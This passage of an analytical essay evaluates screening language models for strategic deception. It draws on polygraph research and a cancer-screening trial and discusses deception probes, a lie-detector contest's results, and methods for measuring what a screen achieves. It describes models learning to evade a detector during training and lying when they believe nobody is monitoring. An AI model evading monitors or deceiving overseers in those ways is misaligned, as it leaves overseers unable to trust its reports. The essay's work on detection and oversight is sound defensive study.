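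Longer follow-up could show whether the extra stage III cancers would otherwise have reached stage IV, and whether the extra early cancers were overdiagnosed. According to NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?*, the team is collecting another 12 months of data. The researchers also plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visits, but the trial was too small to be likely to detect a difference.

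An editorial published with the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*). Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, also said that the data did not support widespread use (The Cancer Letter, 2026, *Letai*).

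Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration were more favourable. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that they voted unanimously that the test was safe, 6 to 4 that it was effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The panel was advising on whether a company may sell the test, which requires less evidence of benefit than offering it to everyone over 50. The editorial's answer seems right for that larger step, because a PPV of 52% justifies investigating a positive result promptly but doesn't show that annual testing helps people live longer.

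### Deterrence and admissions

Supporters of polygraph screening also defend it on grounds that don't depend on how well examiners read the charts. Fear of the test may keep spies from applying for jobs, discourage employees from breaking rules, and lead people to confess. Screening may also reassure the public. The National Research Council thought these benefits plausible but found no direct scientific evidence of their size. Its committee heard that the handlers of John Walker, a naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, told him to refuse any promotion that would require a polygraph test. If the story is true, the polygraph kept Walker out of some jobs but did not stop him from spying.

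These effects depend on what people believe about the test. The National Research Council compares them to the way a window sticker for a nonexistent alarm deters burglars. In "bogus pipeline" experiments, researchers connect people to an inert machine and tell them it is a lie detector. In one, students had received information in advance about how to answer a classroom test. Of the 20 students connected to the machine, 13 admitted having received it, compared with 1 of the 20 questioned without the machine.

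An agency that gets many admissions has therefore learned little about whether its polygraph detects lies. The FBI gave about 27,000 polygraph tests to job applicants between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 applicants deceptive. Almost 4,000 of them had admitted something during the examination. Some admissions may also be false. In another experiment, researchers showed people bogus polygraph results with a strong reaction to a question about a theft they had not committed, and 17% then confessed.

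The committee suggested a comparison like a placebo trial to separate the effect of the test from the effect of believing in it. Some examiners would unknowingly receive another person's charts, and researchers would check whether examiners with the real charts uncovered more of the truth. The committee found no study that had done this.

A developer could try a similar experiment on a language model by telling some copies that a detector is reading their activations, without running one, and telling other copies nothing. If the first group lied less, the announcement would have some value as a deterrent. But the model might still lie when it believed nobody was monitoring it, so the results would overstate its honesty in those situations. The bluff might also fail with models whose training data included papers on how often detectors miss lies.

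A bluff offers no protection during training, because training rewards any lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a detector this way, and the result did not depend on what they believed about it.

Admissions from models could be more useful, since asking takes little effort. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked model organisms whether they had answered truthfully, and this detected lies about as well as a probe did. That result supports asking models but doesn't justify buying a detector. Developers also have to check what models admit, because Llama 3.3 70B sometimes confessed to hidden objectives it had never been trained to have.

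A company might also reassure customers by announcing that it screens every response, but people may then trust the detector too much. The National Research Council learned that when new staff passed a polygraph, some agencies gave them the same access to secrets as other employees before finishing their background checks.

### What a detector adds to other evidence

A detector's incremental value is what it adds to the evidence an operator already has or could get more cheaply. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and automatic log checks find 60 of them. One detector with a sensitivity of 50% might find 30 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40. Another with the same sensitivity might find 45 of the 60 and only 5 of the other 40. The first detector finds four times as many of the lies that the log checks missed.

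The National Research Council found "essentially no evidence" on whether the polygraph improves on background checks and other methods. AI researchers have begun to study the same question for deception probes. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compared monitors that received a probe's score for each token with monitors that didn't, and called the improvements "weak but encouraging".

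The Aletheia's Quest contest of July 2026 offers another comparison. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for three families of models. One leaderboard ranked methods that used only text, and another ranked methods that could also read the models' internals. The research group EleutherAI led both for most of the month. In its text-only method, a small language model first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then lists the reply's factual claims and judges whether the reply is deceptive. The version with internal access adds the probability that the suspect model would say its reply was honest and, in some cases, a probe's score.

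The table gives mean AUROCs on the contest's two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

| Method | Iris | Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best probe | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.644 |
| Organisers' text-only judge | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internal access | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 |

Internal access raised EleutherAI's overall AUROC by only 0.019, but it raised balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.890, which is about a third fewer errors. SAIN, a rival team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day, had a similar gain in AUROC, from about 0.95 with text alone to about 0.97 with internal access.

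The contest probably understates what internal access could add in practice. Most of its lies contradicted common knowledge, such as a claim that Somalia is a type of pasta, so a judge could check them against what it already knew. EleutherAI tested judges on 120 conversations in which the suspect model gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer, although in half of them it did. Judges from three model families told the two halves apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what the suspect knew. That knowledge would not help a judge work out whether a coding agent had read a private log.

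But the probes were also unreliable. All five that EleutherAI tested scored lies as more honest than honest answers on at least one new dataset. Adding such a probe to a good text-based monitor could make the monitor worse. EleutherAI used its probe only when a conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

An operator also has to compare the computing costs of screening methods. The contest allowed 30 minutes for each set of 400 responses, or 4.5 seconds per response. At that speed, a million responses would take 52 days on the same hardware. A probe takes far less computation, so it may be cheaper for large-scale screening. In that case, the operator should ask what a text-based judge adds to the probe.

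### Wilson and Jungner's criteria

In their 1968 World Health Organization report, *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner proposed ten criteria for deciding whether to screen for a disease. The table applies them to a screen for strategic deception.

| Criterion | Deception screen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is important | Meets | A model that conceals sabotage could do great harm |
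| An accepted treatment exists | Cannot yet answer | Developers can withdraw a model, but retraining may only teach it to evade detection |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment exist | Meets | Large developers can check logs, rerun cases and restrict a model |
| The condition has a recognisable early stage | Cannot yet answer | Nobody knows whether small lies precede serious ones |
| A suitable test exists | Fails | Detectors miss many unfamiliar lies, and false alarms outnumber rare true cases |
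| People find the test acceptable | Cannot yet answer | Users may object to strangers reading flagged conversations |
| Experts understand how the condition develops | Fails | Researchers have too few natural cases to study |
| An agreed policy says whom to treat | Fails | Researchers disagree about role-play and harmless lies |
| The cost is reasonable | Cannot yet answer | It depends on the base rate and on how much harm screening prevents |
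| Screening is a continuing process | Meets | Operators can score every response and test each new model |

A new medical screening programme with these results should not go ahead outside a trial. The case for trying a deception screen is stronger, because a false alarm usually takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and doesn't lead to surgery. Running the screen can also help answer some of the open questions. The failures matter much more if a developer treats a lack of flags as a reason to release a model or relax other precautions.

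### Measuring what screening achieves

The number of lies caught is a poor measure of success, since it rises when a model lies more. A better measure is the harm that still occurs, such as false reports that users act on or sabotaged code that reaches a finished product. Developers could measure a screen's effects in at least three ways.

The developer could plant known lies in the traffic without telling the reviewers, and count how many they confirm. This tests the reviewers as well as the detector. If they confirm 70 of 100 planted lies, the programme probably catches between 60% and 78% of lies of that kind. If the detector is a probe, the lies should come from versions of the model it will screen, because it reads that model's activations. The developer has to keep the planted lies away from users, and they may still be easier to find than real ones.

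The developer could stagger the screen's introduction, turning it on for different teams or customers in random order, and compare the harm with and without it. For those still waiting, the system could record scores without showing them to anyone, much as the NHS-Galleri researchers stored the control group's blood. The developer would have to look for harm equally hard in both groups, using methods other than the detector.

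If 1 task in 1,000 led to harm and screening halved that rate, the developer would need about 47,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, each group would need about 4.7 million. Tasks from the same team resemble each other, so the developer would need more tasks than these figures suggest. This method also can't measure the benefit of retraining a model after a flag, because both groups would then use the retrained model.

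Users, log checks and security investigations will later expose some lies that the detector did not flag. The developer could record these in a register, as cancer registries record cancers that a mammogram missed, and look up the scores the detector originally gave them. The register would leave out lies that nobody discovered, so it can only give a minimum for the number the detector missed.

The National Research Council recommended similar work for the polygraph. It wanted agencies to record each examination carefully, track what later happened to the people examined, and run planned experiments within their existing programmes.

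### Who should run the evaluation

The National Research Council also recommended that organisations with no responsibility for detecting deception, and no commitment to a particular technique, should run a substantial part of the research. The Defense Department's polygraph institute both studied the test and trained examiners to use it. The Council's committee considered this a conflict of interest, although it praised the institute's recent efforts to improve its research. A company that builds its own deception detector has a similar conflict, especially if a favourable result would help it release a model sooner.

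NHS-Galleri shows that a trial funded by a manufacturer can still produce a result the manufacturer does not want. GRAIL paid for the trial and was responsible for its design and analysis, working with a university-based trials unit. But the researchers had chosen the main outcome in advance, a national registry supplied the cancer diagnoses, and an independent committee monitored the data. GRAIL therefore could not easily replace the disappointing main result with the better result for stage IV cancers.

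In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such evaluators could choose the planted cases, keep them secret from the detector's developers, and inspect a random sample of unflagged responses. But a group that develops methods for reading models' internals may itself be committed to probes, so while it could help improve a detector, someone else should judge whether the detector is worth using. The company and its evaluators should also agree in advance that error rates and the number of missed planted cases aren't confidential, so that the company can't withhold a poor result.
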